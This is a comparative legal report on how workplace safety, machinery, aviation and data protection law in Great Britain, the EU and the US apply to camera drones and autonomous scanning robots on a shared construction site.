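# Workplace Safety, Aviation and Privacy Law for Autonomous Machines at Work

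## Which laws apply to an autonomous machine on a worksite?

An autonomous machine senses its surroundings and chooses its own movements for at least part of a task, in the air or on the ground. Builders already use drones to photograph progress and inspect façades, and ground robots to scan rooms, lay bricks and dig foundations. Great Britain, the European Union and the United States each lack a single law for such machines at work, so firms that use them have to work out how four older bodies of law apply: workplace safety, product safety, aviation and data protection.

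This report compares the law of those three jurisdictions. Construction comes first because all four bodies of law can apply on a single building site. The report discusses warehouses, factories and other workplaces only where the evidence from them is better. The workplace safety comparison covers Great Britain rather than the whole United Kingdom because Northern Ireland has its own workplace regulator.

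### The example site

In this invented example, workers from six employers share a site in an English city where a tower block is being built. The equipment described is already on the market. One employer is the principal contractor, which British construction law makes responsible for planning, managing and coordinating safety during building work. Another is a survey firm that keeps a 4 kg camera drone in a weatherproof dock on the roof of the site office. Twice a day the drone takes off by itself, flies a stored route around the façade and lands again. An employee of the survey firm watches on a screen in an office across the city and can halt the flight or send the drone back to its dock.

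Indoors, a wheeled robot drives itself around each floor and scans the walls and slabs so engineers can compare them with the drawings. The principal contractor leases it from a supplier. A busy pavement runs along one side of the site, and flats overlook another.

### Four bodies of law

Workplace safety law protects the people who work on the tower and, in Great Britain, others the work puts at risk, such as pedestrians on the pavement. It mainly binds employers, but also the self-employed, those who control premises and, for some duties, individual employees and directors. All six employers on the tower therefore have duties, including those with no say over the drone. The main American statute protects only employees, so a pedestrian injured by a falling drone would have to rely on other law.

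Product safety law applies before anyone on site switches the machine on. It binds makers, importers and sellers, and protects people who use the machine or work beside it. The leased robot falls under machinery law, while drones have their own product rules within aviation law. The *Explanatory Note* to Britain's 2025 amending regulations shows that the drone regulations contain the rules on class labels. In *UAS class marking*, the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), the UK's aviation regulator, describes how it proposed UK-specific standards to go with those labels. The EU also has rules for artificial intelligence. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) argue in *Embodied AI*, a policy paper on AI systems that act in the physical world, that the EU's AI Act and its machinery rules already overlap in "confusing and tangled requirements".

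Aviation law protects other aircraft, and the people and property underneath. It binds the remote pilot and the operator, the company or person legally responsible for running the drone. On the tower, the operator is the survey firm. Aviation law covers a 4 kg camera drone as well as an airliner. *Identifying applicable rules and regulations*, the RIMA project's guide to inspection drones, traces this to the Chicago Convention of 1944, which forbids pilotless aircraft to operate without a state's authorisation, and to the UN's aviation body, which treats drones as aircraft. Aviation law doesn't apply to the wheeled robot, because it never leaves the floor.

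Data protection law protects anyone identifiable in a recording, whether or not they work on the site. It binds the data controller, the body that decides why and how to process personal data. On the tower, that could be the survey firm, the principal contractor or both. The law applies even if nobody intends to film people. According to the RIMA project, footage showing only power lines contains no personal data, but the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies if a drone films identifiable people on its way to or from an inspection. The tower's drone could also film people unintentionally, because it passes the neighbouring flats on every lap.

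Enforcers and penalties differ as much as the duties do. Inspectors from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace regulator, can require a firm to fix a fault or stop dangerous work, according to HSE's *Improvement and prohibition notices*. HSE can also prosecute in England and Wales. According to its *Penalties*, a breach of the main duties can bring an unlimited fine, two years in prison or both, and the Crown Court can bar a convicted director from running companies for up to fifteen years. The United States caps workplace penalties for each violation. *2026 OSHA Civil Penalties Update*, a memorandum from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), gives maximums of $16,550 for a serious violation and $165,514 for a wilful or repeated one (Gilmore, 2026).

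British drone penalties vary widely with the offence. Article 265F (*Penalties*) of the Air Navigation Order 2016 allowed an uncapped fine in England and Wales for the most serious drone offences, but capped the fine for failing to register at £1,000 (level 3 on the standard scale). *The Unmanned Aircraft (Offences and Consequential Amendments) Regulations 2025* (2025) replaced those provisions. The new regulations create separate offences for operators and remote pilots, extend liability to company directors and provide for fixed penalties. The minister Keir Mather told MPs that the new penalties largely replicate the old ones (Hansard, *Draft Unmanned Aircraft (Offences and Consequential Amendments) Regulations 2025*, 2025).

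| Body of law | Great Britain | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace safety | HSE: notices to improve or stop work, unlimited fines, up to two years in prison, director disqualification, court orders to remedy the fault | National labour inspectorates; each member state sets the penalties | OSHA or an approved state agency: up to $16,550 per serious violation and $165,514 per wilful or repeated one under the federal scheme |
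| Product safety | HSE for machinery at work, CAA for drone class marks: bans on sale, recalls, prosecution | National market surveillance authorities: withdrawal, recall, and fines that each member state sets | No general federal approval of workplace robots before sale; makers face lawsuits, and OSHA polices the employer's use |
| Aviation | CAA and police: fixed penalties, fines, prison for the worst offences, loss of permission to fly | National aviation authorities, applying common EU rules; each member state sets the penalties | Federal Aviation Administration: civil fines of up to $75,000 per violation, loss of the pilot's certificate |
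| Data protection | Information Commissioner's Office: orders to stop, fines of up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | National data protection authorities: orders to stop, fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | No general federal statute; state regulators, attorneys general and private lawsuits, depending on the state |

The maximum penalties are a poor guide to what a firm will pay. HSE warns its prosecutors that the maximums do not indicate the right penalty, which depends on a sentencing guideline. A prohibition notice can also cost a contractor more than a modest fine, because work stops while the notice is in force.

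### Automated, remotely piloted and autonomous

British aviation law classes the drone's flight as remotely piloted because a person can step in, however sophisticated the software is. Most people who watched the drone leave its dock would call it autonomous, because nobody is steering.

According to the CAA's *GM1 Article 2(17) Definitions*, an automatic or automated flight follows pre-programmed instructions while the remote pilot is still able to intervene. Edinburgh Napier University's drone glossary reproduces the definition of a remote pilot, which covers both someone who works the controls by hand and someone who monitors an automatic flight and remains "able to intervene and change the course at any time". An autonomous operation is one in which no remote pilot is able to intervene. The Law Commission's *Aviation Autonomy* (2024), a consultation by the body that reviews the law of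 England and Wales, took that definition from article 2(17) of the UK's main drone regulation. It also noted that the common term "highly automated" aviation has no legal definition.

The survey firm's employee doesn't steer the drone, which holds its own position in the wind and might choose its own path around a crane. But the employee can halt it, so the employee is a remote pilot and the flight is remotely piloted. If the firm removed every means of intervening, both the command to halt the drone and the command to send it home, the same route flown by the same software would become an autonomous operation, which would change who holds the pilot's duties. If the radio link drops and the drone returns to its dock on a pre-programmed routine, nobody can intervene for those few minutes, but under the CAA's guidance such an emergency procedure does not count as an autonomous operation.

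The Law Commission's *Aviation Autonomy* (2026), the final report that followed in May, acknowledges that these definitions make it hard for an operation to count as autonomous and easy for it to count as remotely piloted, but recommends keeping them. Some in the industry had imagined a new "flight supervisor" who would oversee many aircraft and override one only in exceptional cases. The Commission concluded that such a person would already be a remote pilot, and that nobody could yet define the new role well enough to put it in law. The present definitions always identify a responsible human when one is able to act, but the category of remote pilot is very broad. It would cover both a person flying one drone by hand and a person monitoring many on screens, although the second may have much less chance of noticing trouble in time. The Government has a year from publication to say which recommendations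 it accepts.

British workplace law has no equivalent test for the wheeled robot. Employers' duties depend on the risk to people, regardless of what the machine is called. Below, "autonomous machine" therefore has its everyday meaning and covers both the robot and the dock drone, while "autonomous operation" has only its aviation meaning.

### Overlap, gap and conflict

Two legal regimes overlap when they cover the same act. If a drone hits a scaffold and falls onto a walkway where people are working, the event is an unsafe flight under aviation law and a possible failure to protect workers under workplace law. Regulators sometimes agree on who handles such cases in a memorandum of understanding, which has no statutory force. Some overlaps are deliberate, as when an aviation rule is written partly for privacy reasons. The RIMA project notes that EU drone law requires operators to register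 even very light drones if they carry a sensor that can capture personal data, with an exception for toys.

No regime fully covers a flight that switches between remotely piloted and autonomous phases. The Law Commission found that the UK's drone regulation does not address such switching. Suppose the survey firm wanted the drone to fly the far side of the tower, where the signal is poor, with no possibility of intervention, and then hand control back to its employee for the landing. The firm would still owe its duties as an employer, but no aviation rule sets the conditions for the handover or determines who is responsible during it. The Commission thought too little was known about the human factors to propose a general rule. It recommended only that, if the Government allows switching, the regulations should specify who is responsible before, during and after.

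Two laws conflict when obeying one makes it harder to obey the other. For example, if a robot brushes past a plasterer, the safety manager may want to keep its video for months to see whether near misses cluster on certain floors or at certain times, but data protection law favours regular deletion and discourages reusing images for unrelated purposes. The contractor can usually satisfy both by deciding in advance how long to keep the footage and by blurring faces, though this takes effort and loses some detail.

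### Why a shared site is harder than a factory

A manufacturer with one plant can fence off a robot, train everyone who walks past it and keep the floor as it was when the robot was installed. *New Risks for Workers at Heights* (Brophy, Albeaino and colleagues) describes the factory as "largely invariable" and treats moving such systems to a changing construction site as a challenge in itself. On the tower, a floor that the robot mapped on Monday may have a new partition and a pallet of plasterboard on it by Wednesday. The workers also change as trades arrive and leave during construction.

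The main difficulty is coordination. Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 92/57/EEC* (1992), the EU's construction sites law, is based partly on the concern that inadequate coordination may cause many accidents, particularly where several firms work on a site at the same time or in succession. It also attributes more than half of construction accidents partly to design choices or poor planning. Lawmakers cited no source for that figure in 1992, so it is better evidence of why the directive emphasizes planning than of what causes accidents today. EU-OSHA's *Directive 92/57/EEC*, a summary by the EU's workplace safety agency, describes how the directive establishes a chain of responsibility between the parties. An autonomous machine adds parties to that chain. On the tower, the survey firm runs the drone, a supplier owns the robot, the principal contractor decides where both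 may go, and the electricians who encounter them work for another employer.

Brophy and colleagues sort the hazards into physical, attentional and emotional ones. A machine can strike a worker, distract someone who should be watching the edge of a slab, or lead its own supervisor to trust it too much. Workers near a camera may feel constantly watched, even if it only measures walls, because they cannot tell what it is for. The paper is conceptual, based on earlier research on attention and stress, and does not count injuries. The feeling of being watched is plausibly worse on a shared site, because an electrician whose employer neither chose the robot nor controls its data has nobody obvious to ask about it.

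Construction was already dangerous without these machines. HSE (2026) counted 126 workers killed in work-related incidents in Great Britain in 2025/26. Construction had the most deaths of any industry, at 25, although farming, forestry and fishing had the highest death rate. The release gives no separate count for drones or robots. Worksites can also endanger people who do not work there. Across all industries, a further 104 people who were not at work died in work-related incidents.

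Passers-by and neighbours have not agreed to the site's rules or attended a briefing. *Unmanned Aerial Devices in UK construction* (Croft and Rhodes, 2026), written by construction lawyers, lists trespass and nuisance claims, aviation offences and data protection duties among the risks of flying from a site close to other people's land. Someone in the flats opposite who objects to the drone could complain to the CAA, the police or the Information Commissioner's Office, or sue. Choosing between these options takes some knowledge of the law, which even officials find hard. The National Police Chiefs' Council's *Intro to UK Drone Law* (2026), produced for police officers, describes drone legislation alone as "complex and difficult to explain succinctly". The CAA's *Review of UK UAS Regulations Opinion and Instructions Document* reports feedback from drone users that the rules can be poorly understood.

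## Who must keep people safe when a robot or drone joins a building site?

On a British building site, almost every business present owes some duty to keep people safe around a robot or drone. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 sets general duties for every workplace. The Construction (Design and Management) Regulations 2015 divide the management of construction projects among named roles, and the Provision and Use of Work Equipment Regulations 1998 govern the equipment people use at work. None of these laws has a rule specifically for robots or drones, so each business's duties depend on how far the general wording covers these machines.

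### The general duties

Section 2 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* requires every employer to ensure the health, safety and welfare of its employees. That includes safe equipment, safe ways of working, training, supervision and a safe place to work. Section 3 requires employers to run their businesses without exposing anyone else to risk. The survey firm therefore owes a section 2 duty to its remote pilot and a section 3 duty to the electricians, the pedestrians and the people in the flats. The electricians' employer also owes them a section 2 duty, even though it has nothing to do with either machine.

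HSE's *Scope and application of section 3 HSWA* lists three conditions for section 3 to apply: an employer or self-employed person, a risk to somebody that person does not employ, and a link between the risk and the conduct of the business. Nobody has to be hurt. In a 1993 case about bacteria in the Science Museum's cooling towers, the Court of Appeal held that a possibility of danger was enough. HSE calls the scope of section 3 "very broad" and has a policy on when its inspectors should enforce it.

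Employees must also take reasonable care of themselves and others and cooperate with their employer on safety. Nobody may intentionally or recklessly interfere with safety equipment. An electrician who tapes over a robot's sensor because the robot keeps stopping in the doorway could break both rules.

Sections 2 and 3 apply only "so far as is reasonably practicable". East Devon District Council's *Health and safety overview* describes this as weighing the degree of risk against the time, trouble, cost and physical difficulty of reducing it. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal held that an employer may leave out a precaution only if the burden of taking it is grossly disproportionate to the risk. Under section 40 of the Act, the accused firm must prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

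Brophy and colleagues point out that a falling drone is more likely to hit someone during building work than before it, because more people are on site. The same reasoning applies within a single day. The survey firm could easily fly at half past six, before the trades arrive and while the pavement is quiet. If it flew at half past eight for better light and the drone fell on a pedestrian, the firm would struggle to show that an earlier flight was not reasonably practicable. It could much more easily argue against having to cover the whole pavement with a protective roof just for the drone.

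### Who manages a construction project

The general duties overlap, so on a site with six employers, each might leave a hazard for another to handle. The *Construction (Design and Management) Regulations 2015* (CDM 2015) address this by assigning specific tasks to each role. Wustemann (2026), in *CDM 2015*, traces the first version of the regulations to an EU directive and to concern that clients and contractors were failing to identify and communicate risks.

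The client, meaning whoever the tower is being built for, must allow enough time and money for the work. If it wants a robot to scan every floor each week, for example, it should allow time in the programme for keeping the floors clear. It must also pass on what it knows about the site and, since several contractors are involved, appoint a principal designer and a principal contractor in writing. If it fails to make those appointments, it takes on the duties of those roles itself. Clients can pay others to help, but the legal duty stays with them. The lawyer Emma Evans, in *CDM 2015 review*, describes a recurring misconception that clients can contract out of their responsibility.

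The principal designer coordinates safety before building starts and must remove or control foreseeable risks as far as is reasonably practicable. On the tower, that might mean scheduling the work so that the robot never has to scan a floor with open edges.

The principal contractor takes over coordination once building starts. It must organise cooperation between contractors, provide a site induction and keep unauthorised people out. It must write a construction phase plan, which sets out the site's safety arrangements and rules, and keep it up to date. The other contractors manage their own work, follow the parts of the plan that concern them and obey the principal contractor's directions.

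It is less clear whether the survey firm is a contractor. CDM 2015 defines a contractor as someone who carries out, manages or controls construction work, which includes preparatory investigation "but not site survey". That exception concerns work before building begins, but photographing a façade is not obviously construction work either. If the firm is not a contractor, the regulations do not require it to obey the principal contractor's directions.

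Other duties narrow this gap. Section 3 applies to the survey firm whether or not it counts as a contractor. The principal contractor must ensure that "employers", a broader term than "contractors", follow the plan where required. Separate regulations from 1999 require employers who share a workplace to cooperate and warn each other of risks. A principal contractor could close the rest of the gap by contract, requiring the firm to follow site rules as a condition of flying.

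### Planning, briefing and stopping

CDM 2015 lists types of work that need specific measures in the construction phase plan, including work with a particular risk of falls, work near high-voltage lines and diving. Robots and drones are not on the list, so they belong in the plan under its general heading of safety arrangements and site rules. A robot may well arrive months after the site opens, so the duty to revise the plan matters more than the original draft. A useful entry for the wheeled robot would cover its floors and hours, who clears its route and what workers should do if it stops. The drone's entry would cover flight times, the ground below its route and what happens if it comes down on the scaffold.

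The site traffic rules also apply to the robot, because "vehicle" in CDM 2015 includes any mobile work equipment. Pedestrians and vehicles must be kept apart. Where that is not reasonably practicable, pedestrians must be protected in some other way, and anyone a vehicle might crush or trap must be warned. The duty to warn people of a moving vehicle falls on its "driver or operator". The robot has no driver, so the duty probably falls on the principal contractor's engineer who sends it out each morning. Read literally, the definition of "vehicle" also covers the drone, though rules about gates and loading bays make little sense for a flying machine.

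The principal contractor briefs everyone through the site induction, but each contractor must also tell its own workers about risks it ought to know about from other contractors' activities. The electricians' employer therefore can't rely on the principal contractor to warn the electricians about the robot. If the drone survey firm is not a contractor, this duty does not cover the drone's risks. The electricians' employer would still have to explain them under section 2, and under a further rule that contractors give workers any information they need to comply with safety law.

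The main law on stopping the machines is the *Provision and Use of Work Equipment Regulations 1998* (PUWER). According to HSE's *Safe use of work equipment*, the regulations cover businesses whose employees use equipment "whether owned by them or not", so leasing the robot doesn't exempt the principal contractor. PUWER also applies to anyone with control over equipment, to the extent of that control. It exempts people who supply equipment by sale or hire purchase, but not those who lease it out. A supplier that services the leased robot or changes its software overnight may therefore keep part of the responsibility.

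"Use" in PUWER includes programming, so the engineer who sets the robot's route needs adequate training. The electricians who walk past the robot are not users, and the induction and their employer's general duty protect them. If PUWER requires equipment to be inspected and it comes from another business, it must arrive with physical evidence of its last inspection.

Where appropriate, equipment must have readily accessible controls that bring it "to a safe condition in a safe manner". For the robot, this can be a red button on its body that anyone can press, provided the robot doesn't stop across an escape route. For the drone, a safe condition normally means hovering, landing or flying back to its dock, because cutting its motors above the pavement could drop it on someone. The only person with a control for the drone is in an office across the city, so a scaffolder who sees it drifting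 towards a crane needs a phone number or radio channel to reach them. CDM 2015 requires sites to test their emergency arrangements at suitable intervals. At the tower, this could mean having a scaffolder call for a halt during a real flight.

One PUWER rule suits ground vehicles far better than aircraft. It requires remote-controlled equipment that moves under its own power and poses a risk to stop automatically when it leaves its control range. That is sensible for a demolition machine, but a drone that loses its radio link and hovers until its battery runs out is not safe. A drone that flies home is much safer, but it has not obviously stopped. The sensible reading is that landing at the dock counts as stopping, though the wording doesn't settle it.

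PUWER generally requires a deliberate action on a control to start equipment, but exempts restarts in "the normal operating cycle of an automatic device". The drone's two scheduled take-offs may fit that exemption. Even if they do, anyone near the dock must have enough time and a suitable way to get clear, which is a reason to put a barrier on the roof and sound a warning before the rotors turn.

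### The European Union

EU law has a similar structure. Directive 89/391, the 1989 general workplace safety law, requires employers to ensure workers' safety in every aspect of their work. Employers who share a workplace must cooperate, coordinate their precautions, and inform each other and their own workers about risks. For construction, Directive 92/57 requires the client or its project supervisor to appoint one or more safety coordinators wherever several contractors will work. It also requires a safety and health plan before the site opens. Appointing a coordinator does not relieve the client of responsibility.

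The main difference is how much power the coordinator has. In Britain, the contractor that runs the site and controls the schedule coordinates safety during building work. The directive also allows a client to appoint an outside consultant, who might see that the robot and the plasterers need the same corridor on the same day but depend on the site manager to keep them apart.

The EU also states the employer's duty more strictly. Directive 89/391 has no "reasonably practicable" limit, although member states may reduce liability for unusual and unforeseeable circumstances, or for exceptional events that due care could not have avoided. The European Commission challenged the British wording at the EU's Court of Justice, but the court ruled in 2007 that the Commission had not proved its case, so the British test remained. The narrower EU exception could still matter when a robot behaves oddly.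 If the manual warns that the robot's sensors can miss glass, a contractor could hardly argue that it was unforeseeable for the robot to hit a glass door or the person carrying it.

### The United States

The Texas Department of Insurance's *Drones for Workplace Safety Fact Sheet* (2025) tells employers that OSHA has no rule specific to drones. OSHA's general construction standards, such as those on overhead work, still apply, as does the General Duty Clause, section 5(a)(1) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970. The clause requires employers to give their employees a workplace free from recognised hazards that are causing, or likely to cause, death or serious physical harm.

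To prove a violation, OSHA has to establish four elements:

- The employer failed to keep the workplace free of a hazard to which its employees were exposed.
- The employer or its industry recognised the hazard.
- The hazard was causing, or was likely to cause, death or serious physical harm.
- A feasible and useful way to correct it existed.

In Britain, the firm must prove that it could not reasonably have done more, whereas under the General Duty Clause OSHA must prove that something more was feasible. OSHA must also prove that the hazard was recognised, which is harder when the machine is new. A manufacturer's warning or an industry standard on mobile robots would help. If the machine behaved in a way that nobody had seen before, recognition would be difficult to prove, at least the first time.

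For shared sites, OSHA has a Multi-Employer Citation Policy, a directive to its inspectors dating from December 1999. It allows them to cite more than one employer for the same hazard, according to four roles. If the tower stood in Texas, they might fall as follows:

| Role | Meaning | Likely employer on the tower | What OSHA expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creating | Caused the hazard | Survey firm, if its drone flies too close to workers | Not to create it, even if only other firms' workers are at risk |
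| Exposing | Has employees exposed to the hazard | Electricians' employer | Fix it if able; otherwise ask for a correction, warn its workers and protect them in other ways |
| Correcting | Responsible for fixing the hazard | Robot's supplier, if it maintains the safety sensors on site | Reasonable care in finding and fixing faults |
| Controlling | Has general authority over the site | Principal contractor | Reasonable care to prevent and detect violations, though less than it owes its own workers |

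One employer can have several roles. The scheme resembles the British division of duties, but it is weaker for robots and drones. Inspectors can cite only exposing employers under the General Duty Clause. They can cite the other three types of employer when a specific standard covers the hazard, but often no such standard exists for drones and mobile robots. If the drone flew too close to the electricians and no construction standard applied, OSHA could cite the electricians' employer, which does not control the drone. It could not cite the survey firm, whose only employee involved is in an office across the city. British section 3 would apply directly to the survey firm.

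The policy was still in force in 2025, but it is not entirely secure legally. In 2018 the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi upheld OSHA's power to cite controlling employers, in a case against the builder Hensel Phelps. The court deferred to the agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended that kind of deference, though it said its ruling did not automatically overturn earlier decisions based on such deference. Because the policy is a directive rather than a regulation, OSHA could also withdraw it without public consultation.

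### A rover on a Montreal building site

Old rules can be applied to a robot article by article, as Belzile, Wanang-Siyapdjie and colleagues (2025), in *From Safety Standards to Safe Operation with Mobile Robotic Systems Deployment*, did in Quebec. The builder Pomerleau planned to use a Jackal, an autonomous wheeled rover made by Clearpath, on a site in Montreal. The researchers examined Quebec's general workplace safety regulation and its construction safety code. Neither explicitly refers to robots, but several articles of the construction code applied:

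- Articles 2.8 and 2.8.2 require the project manager to plan vehicle movements, limit reversing and tell people on site about the precautions. The researchers concluded that the traffic plan must include the robot.
- Article 2.8.4 requires site signallers to wear high-visibility clothing and stay out of vehicles' paths. The researchers extended the clothing rule to any worker a robot needs to detect.
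- Article 2.10 covers protective equipment where a moving part could touch someone. The researchers stress that such equipment limits injuries but does not prevent accidents.
- Article 3.2.1 forbids storing equipment where it creates a danger, which covers a parked robot.
- Articles 3.10.2, 3.10.4 and 3.10.12 require self-propelled vehicles to have effective brakes, an experienced driver or supervisor, and a distinctive horn that people can hear over the site noise.

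These rules don't fit perfectly either. The horn must be within the driver's reach, but a rover has no driver. The researchers extended the signallers' clothing rule to everyone by inference, which goes beyond what the article requires.

They then recommended eight steps. Pomerleau should check the robot against industrial robot standards, introduce it to workers and supervisors, and present the plan to Quebec's safety regulator, making sure the unions know about the robot. It should then map the site, assess the risks, choose precautions, and test them on site, first in staged scenarios and then during real work with feedback from workers. British law does not require anyone to present plans to the regulator before a robot arrives, although the client must notify HSE of larger projects.

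Belzile and colleagues scored each danger on severity, exposure, probability and the chance of avoiding harm, and combined the four scores into an index. Collision with a worker scored 5. Four dangers had the highest score, 6: a worker startled by the robot, a vehicle or worker crushing it, an unexpected component failure, and obstacles in its way. Most of the proposed remedies were cheap, such as a warning sound or small flag, marked lanes, regular maintenance and clear floors. They estimated that these precautions would reduce every danger to 1 except objects falling on the robot and the robot's own strength and speed, which would each fall to 2.

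These scores are expert estimates for an intended deployment, so they don't show that the measures reduced accidents. Some are also hard to follow, because the table gives the lower of its two severity grades to startling a worker, listed as possibly causing "serious injuries", and to component failure, listed as possibly causing electrocution. Another team could reasonably have rated both dangers higher. The list of dangers is probably more useful to another contractor than the scores, especially since being startled scored higher than being hit.

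### What is known about injuries

Nobody publishes a reliable count of people hurt by autonomous machines on building sites. Brophy and colleagues cite a US Department of Labor figure from 2019 that about one in five workplace deaths were in construction, but it covers the whole industry and every cause of death. Reports to OSHA would miss most minor collisions with robots, because employers have to report only deaths, hospital admissions, amputations and eye losses.

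British statistics are no more helpful. Under regulations known as RIDDOR, employers must report certain injuries and "dangerous occurrences", meaning incidents that could have killed or seriously injured someone. HSE's *Consultation document on proposed amendments to the Reporting of Injuries, Diseases*, from April 2026, proposes several new categories of dangerous occurrence. They include objects falling from a building under construction, which HSE expects to add about 450 reports a year, and construction plant overturning, which it expects to add about 75. There is no category for robots or drones. If the tower's drone clipped the façade and dropped onto an empty walkway, it's doubtful that the drone would count as an object falling from a building. A robot that ran into a ladder without injuring anyone would probably go unreported as well.

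More reports would not fix every problem, because HSE also found that people regularly fill in the form incorrectly. But without a label for autonomous machines, an inspector would have to search the free-text descriptions to see whether near misses are increasing.

### Do the general duties already cover autonomous machines?

There is a good case that the existing rules are enough. Section 3 applies when a business exposes someone to risk, whether the risk comes from a crane driver or a navigation program. The Montreal researchers found a dozen or so usable requirements in a code written without robots in mind. According to Construction Management's *CDM 2015 ‘remains fit for purpose’, concludes HSE review*, HSE's latest review of the construction rules found gaps in compliance but did not think they justified changing the regulations. A special law for robots could also go out of date quickly,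 or leave firms arguing about whether their machine counted as a robot.

An objection to these duties is that they give little help with a machine whose behaviour is hard to predict. An employer can't weigh a risk against the cost of reducing it without some idea of its size, which the injury figures don't provide. The more detailed rules often depend on what is foreseeable. PUWER, for example, requires equipment to be suitable in any respect that could foreseeably affect safety, and instructions to cover "foreseeable abnormal situations". This works for a hoist, which fails in a few familiar ways, but is harder to apply to a robot that mistakes a sheet of reflective insulation for open floor the first time it encounters one.

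PUWER has a more specific gap for software updates. It requires inspection after installation or assembly in a new place if safety depends on the installation conditions, and at intervals if equipment deteriorates. It has no equivalent requirement for new software, which could alter how close the leased robot passes to people without any physical change to the machine. The principal contractor would have to review its risk assessment under the 1999 regulations because the change is significant, but those regulations don't specify what to test or how many hours of trouble-free driving would be enough.

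Defenders of the general duties can answer that an employer doesn't have to predict everything a robot will do, because the employer can limit the harm by choosing a light, slow robot and keeping it away from ladders and open edges. The rules on burden of proof also make the employer bear the uncertainty, which gives it a reason to be careful.

The navigation system in *CORNAV* (Ali Pour, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) makes that answer more practical by using a site's drawings and work schedule as well as the robot's sensors. The robot may not enter areas with wet concrete or other dangerous work. It can cross cautionary areas, but the planner penalises routes through them five times as heavily. A language model checks the cautionary areas against safety rules taken from American construction regulations, and closes any that look too dangerous. In tests on data recorded by a four-legged robot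 in an office and on an active building site, using the schedule eliminated every planned entry into a forbidden zone, and the language model caught hazards that the schedule had mislabelled.

Those were planned routes on recorded data, with only a qualitative demonstration on live robots, so they are little evidence of what happens when a person steps out of a doorway. Planning routes this way also makes the robot's safety depend on the schedule. If the roofers start a day early and nobody updates the spreadsheet, the robot may plan a route beneath them. Under CDM 2015 the principal contractor coordinates the work and keeps the construction phase plan current, so it is best placed to keep the robot's copy of the schedule correct. A well-drafted contract would still name the person who does it.

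The general duties work well for deciding who is responsible, at least in Britain, but they give much less guidance on how much care is enough, and small firms have the most trouble with that. The principal contractor can hire a specialist to test the robot. The electricians' employer may have eight staff and no robotics knowledge, yet it has the same kind of duty to its workers and must judge whether someone else's machine is safe to work beside. HSE could help without new legislation by publishing worked examples for common site robots, with separation distances, speeds, and tests to repeat after an update. Design standards for the machines would reduce some of the safety work on site, though they can't specify where other trades will be working on a given day.

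## What must the machine's maker prove before it reaches the site?

The maker of the wheeled robot fixes its weight, its top speed and what its sensors can detect before the principal contractor leases it. Supply-side safety law regulates those choices by setting conditions for selling a machine, whereas the duties of employers and contractors concern its use. The electricians' employer cannot test the robot itself, so it depends heavily on this law.

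The EU has the most detailed rules of the three jurisdictions, so suppose for now that the tower stood in Lyon. On 20 January 2027, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, will replace a directive from 2006. Some copies still give the date as 14 January, which the *Corrigendum to Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) corrected. Makers will have no period in which they can choose between the two laws, because only the directive applies until 19 January and only the regulation from the next day, according to DGUV's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers. Dealers may keep selling robots that lawfully reached the market before the change.

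### How a maker shows that a machine is safe

Annex III of the regulation lists essential health and safety requirements that makers must meet, though they can choose how. For example, a machine must not start unexpectedly, and an error in its control logic must not create a hazardous situation. If current technology can't fully meet an objective, the maker must come as close to it as possible.

The maker must first assess the risks of the machine's intended use and of any misuse it could reasonably foresee. It must design hazards out where it can, add guards or protective devices for those that remain, and warn users only about the risks that are left. It then compiles technical documentation, completes a conformity assessment, signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark. It must keep the paperwork for at least ten years. Authorities can ask for the source code if they need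 it to check compliance.

"Conformity assessment" sounds like an outside inspection, but for most machines the maker assesses its own product. Only some categories need a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has approved to test and certify products. A single robot can involve all three routes:

| Part of the robot | Where the regulation lists it | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|
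| The robot as a whole | Not listed in Annex I | The maker |
| A scanner, sold as a separate component, that stops the robot when someone comes close | Annex I, Part B | The maker, if it follows harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements; otherwise a notified body |
| A vision system that keeps learning and decides whether a person is in the way | Annex I, Part A | Always a notified body |

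Harmonised standards supply the technical detail that Annex III leaves out. The Commission asks European standards bodies to write them, then publishes references to the finished standards in the EU's Official Journal. Under the "presumption of conformity", authorities must presume that a machine built to such a standard meets the essential requirements the standard covers. The testing company Intertek (2026) notes that following the standards is voluntary, but a maker that doesn't follow them must show how its machine meets the broadly worded requirements of Annex III. If a fully compliant robot turns out to be dangerous, a member state can still require its withdrawal or recall.

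The standards are running late. In January 2025 the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to revise the ones they had written under the old directive. A year later, CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026) warned that standards for the new cybersecurity requirements would not arrive until late 2026. CECIMO, the machine tool association, and its allies wanted those requirements to wait until December 2027, when a separate EU cybersecurity law takes full effect. ETUC, the European trade union confederation, opposed delaying these requirements or the ones on AI. When the EU amended the regulation in July 2026, it did not change the January date.

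### A robot without a driver

The 2006 directive's rules on mobile machinery centre on a driver, who may ride on the machine, walk beside it or steer it by remote control. The new regulation adds a category called autonomous mobile machinery. These machines have a mode in which they perform all their essential safety functions within their travel and working area "without permanent interaction of an operator".

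Under machinery law, a machine can be autonomous while a person watches over it. The tower's robot is therefore autonomous even if an engineer can halt it from a tablet. Aviation law classes the drone as remotely piloted because an employee can halt it. Site rules that use "autonomous" for both machines need to state which definition applies.

Where relevant, the machine must have a supervisory function that gives the person watching it, whom the regulation calls the supervisor, an accurate view of its movements and alerts them to danger. The supervisor can use this function only to stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position, and only while able to see the working area directly or indirectly. The safety functions must work on the machine without the supervisor's help. The machine must not be able to run when the supervisory function is inactive. Concrete floors and lift shafts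 block radio signals, so a supervised robot might stop several times a shift on the tower, and the site team would be tempted to ask the supplier for a way round the rule.

Depending on the risk assessment, the robot must work in an enclosed zone with protection around the edge, carry devices that detect people, animals and obstacles nearby, or do both. Fencing off every floor of the tower for a scan would stop other trades working, so the maker of a site robot will nearly always rely on detection. However, an open lift shaft is not an obstacle in the ordinary sense, and sensors that detect only objects standing on the floor could miss it. A broader requirement covers that danger, since the robot's movement must take into account the risks of the area where its maker intends it to work.

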